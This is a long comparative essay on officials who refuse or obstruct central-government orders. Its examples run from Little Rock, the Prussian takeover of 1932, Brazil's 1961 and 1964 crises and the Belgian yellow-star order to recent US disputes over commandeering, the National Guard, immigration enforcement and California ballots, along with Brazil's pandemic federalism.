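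On 23 September a crowd of more than a thousand gathered outside the school. The nine Black students entered through a side door and had to leave within hours. Little Rock's mayor, Woodrow Mann, asked for federal help. Eisenhower took command of the Arkansas National Guard and sent 1,000 paratroopers, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*. The paratroopers left in November, and the Guard stayed under federal command for the rest of the school year.

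Governor Orval Faubus's election gave him more lasting power than his command of the Arkansas National Guard did. The Guard took his orders in early September 1957, but by the end of the month it was taking President Eisenhower's.

The Little Rock school board was exhausted and asked to suspend desegregation for two and a half years. The Supreme Court refused in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). All nine justices signed the opinion individually, which was highly unusual. They held that *Brown* bound every state official and that violence the governor and legislature had helped to cause did not justify delaying the students' rights.

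Arkansas managed to delay desegregation in the short run, despite what the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Aaron v. Cooper* calls a resounding defeat for the state's attempts at delay. Governor Orval Faubus closed Little Rock's public high schools for the whole 1958–59 school year, and they reopened only in August 1959, according to the Civil Rights Digital Library. By then local voters had removed three segregationists from the school board, but voters statewide kept Faubus in office until 1967.

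Other governors copied this public defiance. Ross Barnett tried to keep James Meredith out of the University of Mississippi in 1962, and two people died in the riot that followed. George Wallace stood in a doorway at the University of Alabama in 1963. Both lost because each confrontation took place at a single building on a known date, so the president could send troops there.

School boards resisted desegregation much more successfully by keeping race out of their stated reasons. Southern states passed laws that let the boards assign each pupil to a school on grounds such as academic preparation or "adjustment", and Black families that objected had to appeal individually for their own children. According to figures compiled by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg in *The Hollow Hope*, about 1.2 per cent of Black children in the eleven former Confederate states attended school with any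 white children in 1963–64, almost ten years after *Brown*. By 1972–73 the figure was about 91 per cent.

Rosenberg attributes most of the rise in desegregation to federal money. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government cut off funds to segregated schools, and in 1965 Congress greatly increased school funding, so schools had more to lose. The Supreme Court also rejected token desegregation plans in 1968, so the courts deserve some credit for the later part of the rise. But southern school boards had relied on local elections, staff and paperwork to resist for a decade, and they gave way fastest after their budgets came to depend on federal money.

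### The end of the German states

In 1932 Prussia had about three fifths of Germany's people and the country's largest police force. The Social Democrats, who had led its government for most of the time since 1920, were among the last defenders of the republic in high office. If size and legal powers were enough to protect a state government, Prussia's should have been very hard to remove.

Chancellor Franz von Papen took over the Prussian state government in one day, 20 July 1932. He used an emergency decree from President Hindenburg to dismiss the Prussian ministers and make himself commissioner for the state. His excuse was that Prussia could not keep order, and he cited a street battle around a Nazi march in Altona that had killed eighteen people three days earlier. The army took charge in Berlin. Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, said he would yield only to force, and left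 his office that evening when a small group of police came for him. Soldiers briefly detained the heads of the Berlin police.

The ministers had some reason to give in. They had lost their majority in the April election and were governing as caretakers because no one else had a majority. With about six million Germans out of work, a general strike looked hopeless, and nobody knew whether the police would fight the army. Historians still argue about whether the ministers should have resisted. Karl Dietrich Bracher thought that even a failed resistance would have been worth something to the republic's defenders, while Heinrich August Winkler thought it would have started a civil war that they were bound to lose.

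Prussia sued instead, and Bavaria and Baden joined because the same thing could happen to them. In October the constitutional court in Leipzig found that Prussia had not neglected its duties to the Reich, so Papen could not justify the takeover as a punishment (the forerunner of today's federal coercion). But it let the president temporarily transfer the state's executive powers to a commissioner in an emergency. The ruling left Papen in control of the police, while Otto Braun and his ministers kept their titles and the right to represent Prussia in the upper house of the national parliament.

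Franz von Papen had already begun replacing senior Prussian officials who supported the republic before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Hermann Göring then took over the Prussian interior ministry and its police, which no longer answered to an elected state government. In February, Göring enrolled some 50,000 men as auxiliary police, most of them from Nazi paramilitary groups.

The Nazis took over the other states in March 1933. Nazi paramilitaries would gather outside government buildings, and the central government would declare that the state had lost control and appoint a commissioner. Bavarian politicians had talked of arresting any commissioner who crossed the border, but when the Bavarian premier, Heinrich Held, asked the army for help, it did not intervene.

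The regime did the rest mostly through legislation. A law of 31 March reassigned the seats in the state parliaments to match the national election results. One week later, another law created Reich governors who could appoint and dismiss state governments. On 30 January 1934 the regime abolished the state parliaments and transferred the states' sovereign powers to the Reich, leaving the states as administrative districts. Two weeks later it abolished the upper house, where the states had been represented.

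Prussia's fall made the other states easier to take, since it gave the centre most of the country's police and showed that a state would go to court rather than resist. The case also shows that counting ties can mislead, because Prussia had all five on the morning of 20 July, but its leaders had little confidence that their voters or policemen would act on them.

### Brazilian governors in 1961 and 1964

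President Jânio Quadros of Brazil resigned on 25 August 1961, while his vice-president, João Goulart, was on an official trip to China. The three military ministers thought Goulart was too close to the communists and declared that he must not return to take office, although the constitution plainly made him president.

Leonel Brizola, the governor of Rio Grande do Sul in the far south, refused to accept this. He was Goulart's brother-in-law and belonged to the same party, so he had family and partisan reasons as well as constitutional ones. He took over a radio station, moved its studio into the basement of the governor's palace and broadcast appeals that about a hundred stations relayed. He stationed the state's military police around the palace and gave civilians weapons.

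The government in Brasília threatened to bomb the governor's palace, but sergeants at the nearby Canoas air base stopped the planes from taking off. On 28 August General José Machado Lopes, who commanded the army in the south, went to see Governor Brizola and told him that his troops would support the constitution.

Because the army was divided, the ministers had to bargain. Congress changed Brazil to a parliamentary system, which gave much of the president's power to a prime minister, and Goulart took office on 7 September. Brizola was furious about the compromise. Voters restored the presidency's full powers in a referendum in January 1963.

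João Goulart kept his full presidential powers for little more than a year. On 31 March 1964 troops in Minas Gerais set out to overthrow him with the support of the state's governor, José de Magalhães Pinto, who put its military police at their disposal. The governors of São Paulo and Guanabara (the city of Rio de Janeiro), Adhemar de Barros and Carlos Lacerda, joined the coup. Like Brizola in 1961, the three governors had an electoral mandate and an armed police force, but they used them against the constitutional president.

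Goulart flew to Porto Alegre, the capital of Rio Grande do Sul, where Brizola urged him to fight. But Brizola was now a member of Congress, and the new governor, Ildo Meneghetti, supported the coup and controlled the state police. Goulart decided against a civil war and went into exile in Uruguay. The state's two crises suggest that it mattered a great deal who was governor, though the army was also much more united against Goulart the second time.

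Soldiers arrested Miguel Arraes, the governor of Pernambuco, when he refused to resign. The governors who had helped the coup expected to benefit from it, and Lacerda and Magalhães Pinto both hoped to be president. In October 1965 opposition candidates won the governorships of both men's states. The military government reacted by abolishing the existing parties, and in February 1966 it ended direct elections for governor. It removed Barros from office that year and stripped Lacerda of his political rights in 1968. Brazilians did not elect their governors directly again until 1982, when Rio de Janeiro chose Brizola.

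### Brussels and Antwerp in 1942

Germany occupied Belgium in 1940 and left most of the local administration in place, because its military government had too few people to run the country. Late that year it ordered the municipalities to register their Jewish residents. Brussels and Antwerp both complied.

In May 1942 the German occupiers of Belgium ordered Jews over six to wear a yellow star and told municipalities to distribute them. On 5 June Jules Coelst, the acting mayor of Brussels, replied for the mayors of the whole urban area that they could not take part in a measure that so directly attacked human dignity. He held office only because the Germans had removed and arrested his predecessor the year before, so he knew the same could happen to him if he refused.

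Antwerp's officials handed out the yellow stars that Jews had to wear and stamped their identity cards. In August 1942, when the deportations began, Antwerp's police sealed off streets for a German raid. On the night of 28 August the police carried out a raid themselves and arrested more than 1,200 Jews. The Germans carried out their first big raid in Brussels on 3 September without the city's police. Later that month they merged the Brussels municipalities into a single city under a Flemish nationalist mayor, and Coelst, the mayor of Brussels, lost his post.

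The German occupiers deported about 25,000 Jews from Belgium, nearly all of them to Auschwitz, where most were murdered. The historian Lieven Saerens put the share of Jewish residents deported at about 67 per cent in Antwerp and 37 per cent in Brussels. The rate was about 35 per cent in Liège and 42 per cent in Charleroi, which makes Antwerp the exception.

The mayors' refusal to distribute the stars cannot have caused the whole difference. The Germans distributed them in Brussels anyway, with help from the Jewish association that they had forced Jews to join. They also had the register of names and addresses that the Brussels municipalities had compiled for them eighteen months earlier.

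Withholding the police probably mattered more. But a gap of thirty percentage points in a community of well over 10,000 people means more than 3,000 victims. The raid that Antwerp's police carried out by themselves accounts for fewer than half of them. The police assisted in other raids, but Insa Meinen has shown that the Germans caught many Jews individually or in small groups, often as they tried to hide or flee. She attributes less of the outcome to local police than Saerens does.

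Historians have several other explanations for the gap. Antwerp had a stronger antisemitic movement, which had attacked synagogues in April 1941, and more local collaborators to identify people in hiding. Its Jews lived closer together, near the central station. In the summer of 1942 the occupiers had sent many of the men to forced labour in northern France, where it was easy to put them on deportation trains. The raids in Antwerp also began more than two weeks earlier, before people knew what a summons meant. The main Jewish resistance committee started in Brussels that September and hid thousands of people, but it was slow to get established in Antwerp.

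These explanations are hard to separate from the officials' conduct. A mayor in a city with a strong fascist movement has more reason to cooperate, and people there have more reason to fear hiding a neighbour. An official refusal may also have encouraged residents of Brussels to help, though nobody can measure that now. *La Belgique docile* (2007), a report commissioned by the Belgian Senate, found that Belgian authorities in general had been far too compliant, and the Brussels register contributed to that finding.

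### Counting refusals

A detailed case can show how refusal works and in what order events happened. Only the dates in Taney's opinion, for example, show that the Wisconsin judges withheld a record that Washington already had. Such cases cannot show how often refusal succeeds, because they are not a random sample of all the orders officials have received.

Histories can make refusal look more effective than it was if they record successes more often than failures. Suppose officials refuse a hundred orders and succeed twenty times. If historians record every success but only a quarter of the failures, refusal will seem to work half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The bias can also run the other way, because historians won't know about quiet successes, such as a registrar who deliberately loses a letter until everyone has forgotten it.

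The fugitive slave laws show how large the gaps in the record can be, even for events that newspapers followed closely at the time. Campbell counted nineteen successful rescues, while Lois Horton found more than eighty well-publicised rescues and attempts. Pinsker later found an August 1857 report in a Springfield newspaper that armed Missourians had tried to carry off Black residents of Cairo, in the proslavery south of Illinois. Some of the town's white citizens fought them off and arrested several of them. Campbell's count does not include this case. Cairo had no famous abolitionists and the case never reached the Supreme Court, so people had little reason to remember it.

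Comparing places that received the same order helps because it includes the officials who complied. Antwerp is in the record only because historians wanted to know why Brussels was different. But they chose the two cities because the contrast was stark, and few people have asked what the mayors of Liège and Charleroi did about the yellow stars.

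## Court rulings and recent disputes in the United States

American courts have turned Justice Story's idea that states need not help return runaway slaves into a general rule against commandeering. The Supreme Court set it out in cases about radioactive waste, handguns and sports betting, and state and local officials have relied on it in many recent disputes with Washington.

### Radioactive waste, handguns and sports betting

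In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court reviewed a federal law meant to make each state arrange for the disposal of its own low-level radioactive waste. States that met the deadlines received money, and states with disposal sites could turn away waste from those that fell behind. A state that had arranged nothing by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste and pay for any resulting harm. The Court accepted the money and the limits on access because a state could still decline and bear the consequences. It struck down the ownership provision because it let a state choose only between regulating as Congress wished and owning the waste, and Congress had no power to impose either.

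The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national computer system was ready. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Ravalli County, Montana, and Richard Mack of Graham County, Arizona, objected to doing federal work and brought *Printz v. United States* (1997). The Court agreed with them by five votes to four, although the task was small and temporary. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed to Germany and Switzerland, where the states carry out many national laws. People there believed that this left the states more independent than a large central bureaucracy would. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken later made a similar argument about American states.

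The sheriffs' victory made a practical difference for about seventeen months. In November 1998 the FBI opened its computerised background check system, and gun dealers began contacting the FBI or a state agency that had volunteered to run the checks. Sheriffs kept their right to refuse, but the federal government no longer needed them for the checks.

*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to prohibitions. A 1992 law forbade most states to authorise sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. The law's defenders argued it did not require the states to do anything. Justice Samuel Alito answered that Congress gives a state legislature an order whether it requires a law or forbids one.

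Judge Castner's opinion in *United States of America v. The State of New Jersey* (2026) lists three reasons the Court has given for the rule. Dividing power between two governments makes tyranny by either less likely. Voters can tell whom to blame for a policy if the government that wanted it also has to carry it out. And Congress has to pay for its own programmes instead of passing the cost to the states. The rule covers clerks doing routine work as well as governors, and it applies no matter how important the federal aim is.

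### Federal supremacy and federal money

Valid federal law still overrides conflicting state law. Congress could have banned sports betting directly, and federal agents can enforce federal law in a state that opposes it. But a federal law can displace a state law only if it regulates private people or businesses rather than the states themselves.

The sheriff of Cape May County, New Jersey, wanted to share more information with immigration authorities than his state allows local police to share. He and the county relied on federal statutes that forbid states to limit such sharing. In 2021 an appeals court applied the rule that had protected Sheriff Printz from Congress and ruled against them, because those statutes regulate only governments.

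Congress can often use conditions on federal funding to get states to do what it cannot order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 per cent of a state's federal highway money unless the state raised its drinking age to 21. Such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and they must not compel the state to accept. In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress went too far by threatening to take all of a state's existing Medicaid funding, often more than a tenth of its budget, if the state refused to expand the programme. The Court has never said at what point between these two cases pressure becomes compulsion.

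The Trump administration has tried to attach new conditions to federal funding without waiting for Congress. In April 2025 William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily barred it from cutting off money to San Francisco, Santa Clara County and other places over their sanctuary policies, which limit their help with federal immigration enforcement. Maine lost money for feeding children in the dispute over transgender athletes. It sued and got the money restored, and the Agriculture Department settled that May.

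States can lose grants without having refused anything. The Education Department tried to end grants that Congress had approved for school counsellors and psychologists, and Washington State's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states against it. A judge temporarily blocked the cuts in September 2026 and the case continues, according to *States vs. Federal Overreach*, a list of state victories from the States United Democracy Center, an advocacy body that supports state officials. The states have done well in these cases, but a school can hardly hire a counsellor when the funding depends on a temporary order.

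### New Jersey's order on state property

Mikie Sherrill, the Democratic governor of New Jersey, signed Executive Order 12 on 11 February 2026. It barred state agencies from letting immigration officers without a judge's warrant enter non-public areas of state property for civil immigration enforcement, or use places such as state car parks as a base. Officers could still make arrests in the public parts of state courthouses, and the order did not cover county or municipal courthouses.

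The federal government sued on 23 February. It argued that courthouse arrests are safer because security staff have already screened people for weapons, and that the order obstructed Congress's system for taking custody of deportable prisoners. Castner dismissed the suit on 4 September, finding that none of the statutes requires states to help, though they allow it. The detainer regulation says a local agency "shall" hold a person for up to 48 hours, but an appeals court had ruled in 2014 that detainers are only requests, because a compulsory one would be commandeering.

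The government also said that New Jersey was regulating federal officers and discriminating against them, which states may not do. Castner replied that the state was acting as the owner of its buildings. She added that it could not be favouring its own police over federal officers, because only the federal government enforces civil immigration law. One of her main authorities on ownership was a 2024 decision in favour of Texas, whose Republican leaders had sued the Biden administration for cutting razor wire the state had laid near the Mexican border.

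New Jersey also argued, unsuccessfully, that the lawsuit was pointless because state employees knew the governor's views and would turn immigration officers away even without her order. Castner thought that without the order, each employee would have a choice and some might cooperate. The order replaced many separate decisions with one, which made the refusal more uniform but also gave the federal government a single order to challenge in court.

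Overlapping state and city rules helped Newark and three other New Jersey cities when the federal government sued them for limiting their cooperation with deportations. Judge Padin explains in *The United States of America v. City of Newark* (2026) that such cities generally believe helping with deportations diverts local resources and erodes trust in the police. She held that the government had no standing to challenge city restrictions that the state's own directive also imposed, because the directive would still have applied if the cities had lost.

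Sherrill won by legal means, and States United reported in November that her restrictions were still in place. Other courts have ruled against states and counties that did more than withhold their own help. AP's *Judge tosses DoJ lawsuit challenging a New York law* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Sues NJ Over Order Barring ICE From State Property* (2026) report two of the rulings in this table, and Castner discusses most of the others.

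| State or local measure | Outcome | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on private immigration detention | Unlawful, 2022 | ICE relied almost entirely on private facilities there |
| King County, Washington, stopping ICE's charter flights | Unlawful, 2024 | ICE would have had to change how it moved detainees |
| New Jersey's ban on immigration detention contracts | Unlawful, 2025 | It also stopped private firms from dealing with the government |
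| New York's limits on arrests at state courthouses | Federal suit dismissed, 2025 | The state need not cooperate |
| California's rules on masks and identification for officers | Probably unlawful, 2026 | The rules applied to federal officers themselves |
| New Jersey's Executive Order 12 | Federal suit dismissed, 2026 | The state controlled access to its own buildings |

King County owned the airport, so ownership alone does not settle such cases. Castner distinguished that case partly by how much the federal government depended on what the county had blocked. ICE needed the airport, but it could do without New Jersey's back offices and state car parks. Local governments have more practical power when the centre depends on them more. But if they use that power to block access to contractors or facilities, the centre's dependence can count against them in court. They are on safer legal ground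 when they withhold their own employees' labour.

### Sheriffs and counties against gun laws

Conservative officials have used the same methods to resist gun laws. In 2021 Missouri's Second Amendment Preservation Act declared certain federal gun laws invalid in the state and let people sue any police force that helped enforce them, with a penalty of $50,000 per violation. Some Missouri police withdrew from joint task forces with federal agents. A federal appeals court struck down the Act in August 2024. The court accepted that Missouri could withhold its officers' help, but not by declaring federal law invalid. A statute that only told the state's police not to help might well have survived.

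Most county refusals have concerned state gun laws, so they only partly resemble disputes with Washington. After Democrats won control of Virginia's legislature in November 2019, more than 90 of the state's 95 counties passed resolutions supporting gun rights, many of which called the county a "Second Amendment sanctuary". Virginia's attorney general said the resolutions had no legal force, and the legislature passed several gun laws anyway. An Oregon appeals court ruled in 2023 that state law overrode a county's ordinance against enforcing gun laws.

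The sheriffs were harder to overrule than the resolutions. Illinois banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles in January 2023 and required existing owners to register theirs. Most of the state's 102 sheriffs said they would not check whether people had registered, or would not jail them for that offence alone. They could refuse without winning a court case because a state without enough police of its own has no easy way to make a sheriff look for unregistered rifles.

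El Paso County, Colorado, shows the risk of this kind of refusal. In 2019 it opposed a new state law that lets police or relatives ask a judge to remove guns from a dangerous person. The sheriff's office adopted a policy of not seeking these orders except in urgent circumstances. Deputies arrested a resident in 2021 over a bomb threat, and nobody sought an order after the charges were dismissed. In November 2022 the same person killed five people at Club Q, an LGBTQ nightclub in Colorado Springs. Nobody can know whether an order would have prevented the killings. The office had never had to defend its policy before a judge, and the people exposed to the risk had no part in making the policy.

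Democratic governors have been reluctant to copy Missouri's withdrawal from federal task forces. Boguslaw (2026), in *Blue State Governors Are Rolling Over for Trump's FBI*, asked all 24 of them about the FBI task forces that include state and local police and investigate political speech and organising. None said they would move to end police participation, and only two answered at length. His *New Republic* article openly criticises them, and a governor who ignores a magazine's questions has not necessarily chosen to cooperate. Still, the police continued to take part while several of these governors were fighting the president in court.

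### The National Guard

A state's National Guard normally answers to its governor. A federal statute lets the president take command of it if there is an invasion or rebellion, or if he cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". Trump used this power in June 2025 to send California's Guard to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, over Governor Gavin Newsom's objection. A district judge ruled the deployment unlawful, but an appeals panel let it continue, according to Vanguard's *US Supreme Court stops Trump's National Guard deployment in Chicago* (2025). That autumn, Trump also tried to send troops to Portland and Chicago.

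The Chicago case, *Trump v. Illinois*, depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The administration said the term included civilian officers such as immigration agents, which would let the president call up the Guard whenever ICE could not handle protests. On 23 December 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the term probably meant the military. Under that reading, the president could call up the Guard only where he could legally use the military to enforce the law and the military was not enough. Federal law generally forbids using soldiers as police, and the administration had not identified an exception that covered Illinois.

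The vote was six to three. Law Dork reported that Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on the narrower ground that nothing showed Trump had found the military insufficient. Justices Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented, and Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately. WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025) reports that Alito asked why the president's own constitutional authority to protect federal officers and buildings was not enough.

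The order was temporary and applied only to Illinois, but on 31 December Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The Court did not rule on the Insurrection Act, the kind of power Eisenhower used at Little Rock, so Trump could still invoke it.

California's own victory did not come until October 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that there had been no rebellion in Los Angeles. Courts give presidents wide latitude on such questions, but the judges found that Trump's claim fell outside any "range of honest judgment", according to Newsroom America's *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), which draws on a press release from Newsom's office. The Justice Department had tried to drop its appeal, but the court refused to let it, as Moore (2026) noted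 in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*. That refusal left the states with a ruling they could cite later.

The governors of Illinois and California both won in court. But the National Guard obeyed the president once he took command of it, as it had at Little Rock, and the appeals ruling in California's case came sixteen months after the soldiers first went to Los Angeles.

Other governors cooperated. Minutes after the Supreme Court's order, Jeff Landry, the Republican governor of Louisiana, announced that hundreds of Guard troops would go to New Orleans, as Lonsdorf reported in *SCOTUS rules Trump can't send National Guard to Chicago without governor's permission* (2025). A governor's consent changes the legal position because the president no longer has to take command against the state's wishes. Greg Abbott of Texas let Trump send Texas troops to Illinois over the Illinois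 governor's objections. In Memphis, where Tennessee's governor had welcomed the Guard, local officials had to sue their own state.

Phil Scott, the Republican governor of Vermont, declined in August 2025 to send his state's National Guard to Washington, DC, and Kevin Stitt, the Republican governor of Oklahoma, publicly criticised the use of one state's troops in another. But the governors who sued over the deployments were Democrats, as Bulman-Pozen's account of partisan federalism would predict.

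### The Minneapolis immigration operation

The federal government used its own officers in Minneapolis, so the governor could not stop the operation through his control of the Guard. In January 2026 those officers killed two American citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Jacob Frey, the Democratic mayor of Minneapolis, demanded that the operation end. Elizabeth Kautz, the Republican mayor of nearby Burnsville since 1995, told the Associated Press that she had started carrying her passport around her city.

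Minnesota, Minneapolis and St Paul asked a federal court to stop the operation, arguing that sending so many armed officers was a way of forcing them to give up their sanctuary policies. One piece of evidence was a letter that Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Governor Tim Walz on the day agents killed Pretti, asking Minnesota to repeal those policies and hand over its voter rolls and welfare records. But on 31 January Judge Katherine Menendez declined to halt the operation. The rule against commandeering clearly forbids orders to state officials, but no earlier case had clearly extended it to pressure from a surge of federal officers.

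The operation wound down anyway. In early February Tom Homan, the president's border czar, withdrew 700 of the roughly 3,000 officers. He said more county jails were handing people over to ICE, so it needed fewer officers to find people on the streets. About a week later he announced the operation would end.

Minnesota's leaders therefore did not win through law. The federal government's need for local help mattered mainly because some sheriffs provided that help, which made it easier for the government to leave. Public anger over the killings probably mattered more, since the administration had already replaced the officials in charge before Homan announced the withdrawal. Withholding staff also had limits, because Minneapolis kept its police out of immigration enforcement throughout but could not protect its residents this way from the people Washington sent instead.

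### The 20,000 California ballots

California's election officials had a stronger position because they held the ballots. When the Justice Department sued on 15 October 2026 over the 20,000 disputed ballots, it called setting them aside a modest request that would let officials count lawful votes later. It also had reason to hurry, because once officials verify the signature on a postal ballot's envelope, they separate the ballot from the envelope to keep the vote secret, and nobody can retrieve that ballot afterwards.

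Judge David Carter refused the Justice Department's request on 28 October. He thought that setting a vote aside did lasting harm, and that the government could instead prosecute individual noncitizens who voted, according to BTPM's *Judge denies the Justice Department's bid to stop processing California ballots* (2026). The Ninth Circuit agreed two days later by two votes to one, with a Trump appointee in the majority. The majority relied on the states' power to run elections, the principle that courts should not change the rules just before a vote, and a federal law against systematically removing voters in the 90 days before an election. On 2 November, the day before the election, the Supreme Court rejected the government's appeal in a single line, without asking California to reply.

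The list had weakened the government's case. Data scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, obtained it through another lawsuit and found that 42 per cent of the names were not on the state's current voter roll, according to KJZZ's *The Supreme Court rejects a DOJ push to separate California ballots* (2026). Some of the remaining names belonged to naturalised citizens. In San Francisco, Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred the administration from threatening officials who kept processing ballots. In Washington, Judge James Boasberg found that the demands probably violated the Constitution, as AP's *Supreme Court rejects Trump administration push to set aside 20,000 California ballots* reported.

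California won in court, but it also helped that the federal government depended on county staff, who were already counting the ballots. Federal agents could have tried to seize the ballots with a warrant, which would have bypassed both the county staff and the ruling the government had just lost. The FBI had used a search warrant in January 2026 to remove the 2020 ballots from Fulton County, Georgia. Before California's election, Newsom wrote to the state's four chief federal district judges to warn them about similar warrants, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Warns Federal Judges of Risk in Seizing Ballots* (2026).

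In late November the Ninth Circuit approved the Justice Department's request to drop the case, according to The News International's *US appeals court ends legal fight over 20,000 California election ballots*. Carter had appointed an expert to examine how the department had made its list, and a hearing had been due on 13 November. The dismissal prevented that examination, although prosecutors were still using the list to find people to charge, the Los Angeles Times reported. They had arrested more than 30 noncitizens on registration charges in recent weeks, according to CBS News' *DOJ moves to drop its lawsuit*, so the government's suspicions had some basis.

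Washington State resisted a similar demand. Its secretary of state, Steve Hobbs, said many of the more than 400 people on the list he received were in fact citizens (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to force California to separate mail ballots*, 2026).

Two years earlier, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, had resisted the federal government over the same subject from the opposite side. In August 2024 he ordered officials to speed up the removal of suspected noncitizens from the rolls. Voting rights groups found about two dozen lawful voters among those removed. They and the Biden administration's Justice Department sued under the 90-day rule and won in two courts. The Supreme Court then voted six to three to let Virginia proceed with removing about 1,600 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court OKs Virginia GOP's last-minute bid to purge alleged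 noncitizens* (2024). Both states defeated the federal government through law, although California did so to count voters' ballots rather than to remove voters from the rolls.

### State judges

State judges have less freedom to refuse than sheriffs or clerks. The Constitution expressly requires them to apply federal law, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1947 that state courts must hear federal claims if they would hear similar claims under state law. *Printz* did not change this duty.

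Hannah Dugan, a county judge in Milwaukee, went beyond declining to help federal agents and obstructed them. On 18 April 2025 agents waited in the corridor outside her courtroom to arrest Eduardo Flores-Ruiz, a Mexican man who was there on misdemeanour battery charges. They had a warrant issued by immigration officials without a judge's approval. Dugan sent agents to the chief judge's office and then directed Flores-Ruiz and his lawyer out through a door that jurors normally used. Agents saw him leave and caught him outside after a short chase.

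A week later the FBI arrested Dugan, whom the county's voters had elected. She argued that judicial immunity protected what she did in her courtroom, but the trial judge disagreed. In December 2025 a jury convicted her of obstructing a federal proceeding, a felony, and acquitted her of the lesser charge of hiding a person from arrest. She resigned in January 2026.

Dugan's prosecution helps explain why New Jersey wrote its order as it did. Under the order, a state employee may refuse to unlock an office for agents who lack a judge's warrant, and can cite a public instruction from the governor. Dugan, by contrast, acted alone, in a hurry, and for one man whom agents were trying to arrest.

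Hawaii's Supreme Court confined its resistance to a written opinion. Police on Maui had arrested Christopher Wilson in 2017 for carrying a loaded pistol without a licence. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that people have a right to carry handguns in public for self-defence, and Wilson asked the Hawaiian courts to dismiss his charges. The state's justices refused in *State v. Wilson* (February 2024). They held that Hawaii's constitution gives individuals no such right, although its wording on guns closely follows the Second Amendment. They also attacked the federal court's reliance on eighteenth-century history and wrote that its ruling clashed with the "spirit of Aloha".

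The US Supreme Court declined to take the case that December, partly because it had not yet gone to trial. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, criticised the Hawaiian court for failing to take the federal right seriously. The state court prevailed for the time being by legal means, because state judges have the last word on what their own constitution means. But a state constitution cannot take away a federal right, so the Hawaiian justices also had to address the Second Amendment. They held that Wilson could not rely on it to challenge the licensing rules because he had never applied for a licence. Unlike the Wisconsin judges in the Booth case, they did not release anyone from federal custody or withhold a record from the US Supreme Court. Their disagreement gave the federal government no order to enforce against them, and Hawaiians who did apply for a licence kept the same federal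 right as before.

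## Court rulings and recent disputes in Brazil and Germany

American states may stay out of a federal programme altogether, but Brazil and Germany expect their states to carry out national law. State officials there therefore seldom claim a general right to refuse. Instead, they dispute who had the power to decide, or they carry out the law slowly.

### Brazil's division of powers and federal intervention

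Brazil adopted its present Constitution in 1988, three years after the military gave up power. It divides government among the Union (the national level), 26 states and a Federal District, and more than 5,500 municipalities, which are members of the federation in their own right. Only the Union makes criminal law. All three levels share the duty to provide health care, and the Union is supposed to set general rules while the states fill in the rest. Municipalities legislate on matters of local interest. Governors command the state police forces, which do most of the country's policing.

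Federal intervention allows Brazil's president to take over part or all of a state's executive for a limited time. The Constitution allows it only on listed grounds, such as a serious breakdown of public order, long-unpaid debts or a failure to carry out federal law. The president's decree must state its scope and duration and go to Congress within 24 hours. If the ground is that a state is not carrying out federal law, the prosecutor-general must first persuade the Supreme Court, which makes the ground closest to refusal one of the hardest to use. Mayors are even better protected, since only a state government can intervene in one of its cities.

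Presidents have intervened three times under this Constitution. In February 2018 Michel Temer put an army general in charge of policing and prisons in Rio de Janeiro, and in December he took over the whole government of Roraima, where unpaid police and prison guards had stopped work. In January 2023 President Lula took control of policing in the Federal District on the afternoon supporters of his predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. No president has yet intervened against a governor determined to resist, since the governors of Rio and Roraima had agreed to the takeovers and the governor of the Federal District apologised to Lula.

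A state is even safer from intervention if it doesn't openly defy anyone. Creditors asked the Supreme Court for intervention in São Paulo because the state was not paying court-ordered debts. The Court refused in 2003, finding that the state was short of money and was not deliberately disobeying.

### Governors and mayors against Bolsonaro in the pandemic

On 24 March 2020 President Bolsonaro told Brazilians on television that Covid-19 would be no more than a "little flu" for him, and called on states and cities to reopen shops and schools. São Paulo's statewide quarantine began the same day under Governor João Doria, who had campaigned as Bolsonaro's ally in 2018. Ronaldo Caiado, the governor of Goiás and a doctor, had also been an ally, but broke with Bolsonaro the next day.

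Bolsonaro had already tried to take the decision away from them. On 20 March he issued a provisional measure, which has the force of law until Congress votes on it. It let the president list the essential services that had to stay open and made limits on travel depend on advice from a federal health regulator. The Democratic Labour Party challenged the measure in a direct action of unconstitutionality, ADI 6341.

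On 15 April 2020, the full Supreme Court left the measure in force but interpreted it narrowly. The president could list essential services, provided that he respected each level of government's responsibility for health. The justices relied on the shared duty to provide health care and on a clause requiring a decentralised health system. States and cities could therefore order closures without federal permission. In a separate case that month, Justice Alexandre de Moraes held that their measures would stand even if a later federal act contradicted them.

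Bolsonaro tested the ruling in May by adding gyms, barbers and beauty salons to the list of essential services. Many governors said they would ignore him, and the salons in their states stayed shut. He later claimed that the Court had forbidden him to act against the pandemic. The Court published a denial in January 2021, and it was right, because the ruling gave the states a power without taking away the Union's. In March 2021 he sued three governors over their curfews, but a justice dismissed the case because Bolsonaro had signed it himself, without the government's chief lawyer.

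Legal power would have been less useful to the states if they had depended on the federal government for their figures. In June 2020 the health ministry stopped publishing the total number of Covid-19 deaths. The state health departments had their own counts. A group of newspapers and websites began adding these up every day, and the states' health secretaries also set up a public tally. Moraes ordered the ministry to restore its totals, and it did so within days.

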